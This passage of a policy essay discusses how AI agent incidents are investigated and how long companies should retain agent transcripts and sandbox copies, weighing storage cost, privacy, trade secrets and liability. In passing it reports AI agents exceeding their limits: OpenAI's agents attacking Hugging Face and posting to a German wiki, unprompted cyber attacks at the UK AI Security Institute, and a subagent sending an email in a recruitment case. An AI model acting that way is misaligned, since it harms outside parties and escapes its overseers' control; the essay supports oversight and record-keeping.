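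But OpenAI could have refused, and another company still can. The excluded subjects were important too. METR's report describes in detail how agents attacked another company, but METR couldn't assess whether OpenAI's staff responded properly to the warnings they received in June and July. That question may matter more to an inquiry into who should be held responsible for the attack.

Relying on consent also means that METR needs good relations with AI companies. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. METR says this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its main conclusions. Refusing payment removes financial pressure but not the need to stay on good terms with developers.

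The AI Office's new powers are a partial alternative. When a system's provider also developed the underlying model, the Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help supervise the system, and the company couldn't choose their questions. However, the Office may use what it collects only to apply the AI Act, and it must publish its decisions but doesn't have to publish the evidence. The public might therefore learn less from a compulsory inspection than it did from METR's invited visit.

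A combination of regulators who can compel access and independent researchers who can publish what isn't confidential would probably work best. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing some of the incident data, or reporting regularly on trends, so that the public still learns from confidential investigations.

An organisation can also investigate itself and report promptly without a legal deadline. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its own incident, and later published a technical report. This was good practice, but outsiders can rely only on the Institute's account of what the transcripts contained.

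### How long should companies keep the records?

Storage cost is a weak argument against keeping transcripts. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and the average transcript is 5 MB. Six months of transcripts would come to about 9,000 GB, which would cost $180 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Making them quickly searchable would cost more.

Sandboxes, by contrast, are expensive to store in full. If the company saved a 2 GB copy of every sandbox for six months, it would accumulate 3.6 million GB and pay $72,000 a month to store it. Keeping the copies for only two weeks would cut the bill to about $5,600, and saving only changed files would cut it further. The company could then keep a sandbox's copy for longer if something in it looked wrong.

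Privacy is a better reason for caution. The recruitment company's transcripts contain applicants' medical histories, and every extra month of storage increases what a thief or a careless employee could expose. Some customers therefore have agreements under which the model provider keeps nothing, so if the customer keeps no transcripts either, nobody has a copy. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict approval could at least keep out customers likely to misuse the models.

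A company can reduce the privacy risk by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. Run identifiers, parent links, times and tool names reveal relatively little about the people involved, so a company could keep them for years. It could encrypt the text, restrict who may read it and delete it sooner. In the recruitment case, the remaining records would still identify the subagent that sent the email, but not why it did so.

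The text therefore has to be kept long enough for somebody to notice the harm. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face after about nine days, so a 30-day limit would have been enough there. But outsiders didn't publicly connect OpenAI's agents to the German wiki until September, more than two months after most of the posts. Six months would have covered both cases. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period that a company extends when it suspects an incident, with longer periods for agents that can spend money or advise on financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the standard period is months rather than days.

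Trade secrets are mainly a reason not to publish records, since a company can keep a transcript without showing it to competitors. In California and New York, developers may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish if they explain why, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither state applies this retention rule to agents' transcripts. If they did, a regulator or court could later check whether the material a company removed was a trade secret or only embarrassing.

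Companies may also fear that detailed records will help someone sue them. Ezell and colleagues warn that unclear liability rules discourage thorough documentation, and a company that deletes everything after a day may be harder to blame than one that keeps good logs. A minimum retention period would remove much of that advantage. The EU's six-month minimum will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027, but usually not to ordinary coding agents.
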